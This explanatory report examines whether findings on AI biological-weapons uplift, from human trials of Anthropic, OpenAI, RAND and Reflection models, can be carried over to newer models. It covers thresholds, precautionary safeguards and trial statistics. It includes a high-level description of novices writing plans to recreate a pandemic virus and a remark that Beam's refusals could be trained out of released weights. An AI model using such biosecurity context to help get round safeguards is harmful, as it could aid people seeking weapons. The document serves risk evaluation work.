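Some of the improvement came from giving participants four days instead of two. Judging by Anthropic's uplift ratios, the internet-only groups also improved, from about 27 to 34 points on a 100-point scale. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 22 points higher than their internet-only group, and those with Opus 4.5 about 33 points higher, but the ratios look similar, at 1.82 and 1.97. Whether the trial revealed a large change that the automated tests missed therefore depends on whether uplift is measured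 as a difference or a ratio, and on how much a better model gains from two extra days.

Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important sign of increasing capability: an uplift ratio above 2 and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The measured ratio of 1.97 is so close to 2 that, with ten people using the model, the true ratio could almost as easily be above 2 as below it. Anthropic acknowledged that its case for placing Opus 4.5 below the advanced level was "less clear" than it would like.

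Three months later, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, after further analysis and consultation with experts. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures. But people using Mythos Preview, the next model in the series, averaged 4.3, which would have met the old criterion but not the new one.

The lower threshold is easy to defend, since Anthropic had said in November that its thresholds were very conservative and might change. But a bridging argument applies one threshold to two models, and here the threshold changed between the reference model and the next ones. Anyone carrying the conclusion about Opus 4.5 forward needs to check which threshold they are using.

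The reference result can also change. The Opus 4.6 card reports an average of 0.61 for people using Opus 4.5, down from 0.668, and 5.6 critical failures, down from 5.8. The figures for Opus 4 are unchanged apart from rounding. If the internet-only average stayed at 0.34, the uplift ratio for Opus 4.5 would fall from 1.97 to 1.8.

#### Sonnet 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model that does worse than the company's Opus and Mythos models on almost all benchmarks. Because Sonnet 5 "does not push the capability frontier", Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming on it. Anthropic did run five automated biology tests, found the model's capabilities "broadly comparable" to those of Opus 4.8, and concluded that Sonnet 5, like Opus 4.8, gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop novel weapons. It said it was uncertain how much Sonnet 5 might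 speed up people who already have the expertise.

"Broadly comparable" is a weaker claim than "no higher on any relevant test", and Anthropic doesn't state a margin. Only two of the five tests concern novel weapons, and both involve predicting or designing biological sequences. The advanced level covers much more, from design through testing to use. A model no better than Opus 4.8 at sequence problems could be better at guiding a team through the rest of that work, and no trial would have revealed it.

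The rule about the capability frontier is still a sensible way to ration trials. If Anthropic had run human trials on every model, it would have had less money and fewer qualified participants for trials of Mythos Preview and its successors. The rule works best when a stronger model from the same company has recently been through a trial, and when the weaker model is worse at biology as well as at coding and office work.

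### Precautions carried forward

Anthropic had treated Sonnet 4.6 as possibly able to give significant help to people with basic training. It judged Sonnet 5 more capable overall and therefore applied the same kinds of protection, including classifiers, restrictions on who can turn them off, and security against theft of the weights.

This practice began with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution, made because it "could no longer confidently rule out" significant help to people with basic training. No trial had shown that uplift was above a threshold. Failing to rule out high uplift carries forward in the same way as a finding of high uplift would. If the evidence can't exclude it for R, and N is at least as capable, the same evidence can't exclude it for N.

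If Sonnet 5 gives little uplift, Anthropic has blocked some harmless questions and spent money on unnecessary protections. That error is also less dangerous than being wrong about the advanced level, which would mean the model has less protection than it needs.

The comparison group is more stable at the basic level too. In the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic defines success relative to tools available in 2023, so a new model can't look safer merely because free chatbots have improved since then. But the internet-only groups in later trials used a newer internet, so those trials may understate uplift relative to 2023 tools.

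OpenAI has reasoned similarly. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5 the following month. By contrast, its comparison of gpt-oss with o3 used an older model that was below "High" to judge a new one. Google also took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the summer of 2025 without having established that uplift was high.

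A precaution can stay in place after the evidence no longer supports it, and developers rarely say what findings would lead them to drop it. If a large trial ruled out more than a small uplift from a model, the developer could drop the precaution for that model and weaker ones, but stronger models would need their own trials.

### Old null results and stronger models

A finding of low uplift for one model doesn't carry over to a more capable model, but people are tempted to apply it when no newer trial exists.

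The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and OpenAI each published an influential study in January 2024. RAND had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with an LLM as well. Experts judged the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. With access to GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

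Neither OpenAI nor RAND claimed that its result would hold for later models. OpenAI summarised its result as "at most a mild uplift", but added that it was inconclusive and a starting point for further research. Anthropic quotes the advice of RAND's researchers that "it is prudent to monitor future developments in LLM technology".

Policymakers had little other controlled evidence. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president, reported on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it. A week before the report, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model much stronger than those available when RAND did its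 study.

The NTIA's position is defensible because its conclusion was provisional. A government that ignored every trial of an outdated model would have to rely on expert opinion, which can also be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the Active Site trial showed. An old null result gives some reason to doubt predictions of very large uplift, particularly from models only slightly stronger than R. But it can't support a claim that the newest models are safe, and it becomes less informative with each new generation of models. Monitoring makes up for this only if somebody then runs new trials.

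In September 2025, Anthropic described its own trials as an update to the result of RAND's 2023 experiment, which was published in January 2024. It noted that the earlier experiment had a similar design and that models had become substantially better since. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. The comparison isn't exact, because the two organisations used different participants, time limits and grading, but it suggests that applying RAND's null result to Opus 4 would have been wrong, at least for written plans.

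Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory pilot raised a similar problem, but with applying results to harder tasks rather than newer models. Because even the internet-only group did well, Anthropic thought that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, might hold novices back less than many experts believed. It cautioned that the tasks were basic. In the Active Site trial, few novices completed the harder sequence of tasks.

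#### How people read the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their paper, and most responses in 2026 treated the results as limited to models from that time. For example, METR used the trial to argue for repeating such trials regularly, and Rodriguez and colleagues looked for reasons why newer models might do better.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed did extend the result, since they expected 2026 models to raise the success rate only slightly. They were predicting that higher scores would hardly raise uplift for novices, which isn't a bridging argument because nobody claimed that the newer models score no higher. The prediction could be right, since a lack of manual skill and time may hold novices back however good a model's advice is. But the evidence for it comes from a single set of models, so it can't show how much uplift rises from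 one generation to the next.

Some critics argued that novices were the wrong people to study because people with partial training should benefit from a better model first. Partly trained people know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. If the critics are right, a trial with novices would give a late warning. Others replied that there are far more novices than trained biologists, so even a small uplift for novices could matter more. Neither argument is evidence against the trial's result, but the first is a strong reason not to apply it to more skilled users.

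### Beam and a new trial before release

In November 2026, the company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small uplift trial of a pre-launch version of Beam. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone could already use.

The automated scores didn't allow a simple bridging argument, because Beam was ahead on some biology tests and behind on others:

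| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology (advanced research questions) | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| DNA-order screening task | 27.9% | 46.2% |

Beam's leads are small enough to be due to chance, since the two tests have only 107 and 100 questions. But those tests are also the closest to practical work with dangerous viruses.

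Reflection recruited people who had no scientific or technical education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without being told which model they had. Reflection excluded one further person who didn't finish. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus and could rely only on their assigned model. No laboratory work took place. An expert then graded each plan on 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the final score. The rest depended on how far the plan got through the sequence of stages.

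| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1. If Beam and Kimi K3 were equally helpful, this participant would have been just as likely to be in the Beam group, which would have made Beam look much more dangerous.

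Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* discloses most of these limits: the difference isn't statistically significant, a few people can change the averages, the study covers a single pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It nevertheless concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

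The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without a model. The low scores do suggest that neither model lets most novices write a good plan in five hours, but ten people per group is too few to rule out exceptions. Nobody using Beam scored above about 4, but that result is compatible with up to 26% of similar people scoring higher (a one-sided 95% limit). One of the ten people using Kimi K3 did score far higher.

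Refusals make the result harder to interpret. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection describes the model in the trial as a pre-launch checkpoint and doesn't say that it removed the safeguards. If Beam's users scored low partly because it refused to help, the result depends partly on a safeguard that anyone who downloads the weights could train away.

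Reflection used the trial to support an argument about marginal risk. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons under its own safety framework, which means that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Showing this doesn't require a group without a model, so comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes sense. But the trial was too small to show that Beam adds no material threat beyond those models. Reflection would have needed about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 20% success rate.

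A trial of that size might be feasible before a release. The 400 participants would spend five hours each, or 2,000 hours in total, compared with up to about 24,000 for the 153 people in the Active Site trial. Experts would have to grade 400 plans, and the trial would still measure only what people can write down. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.
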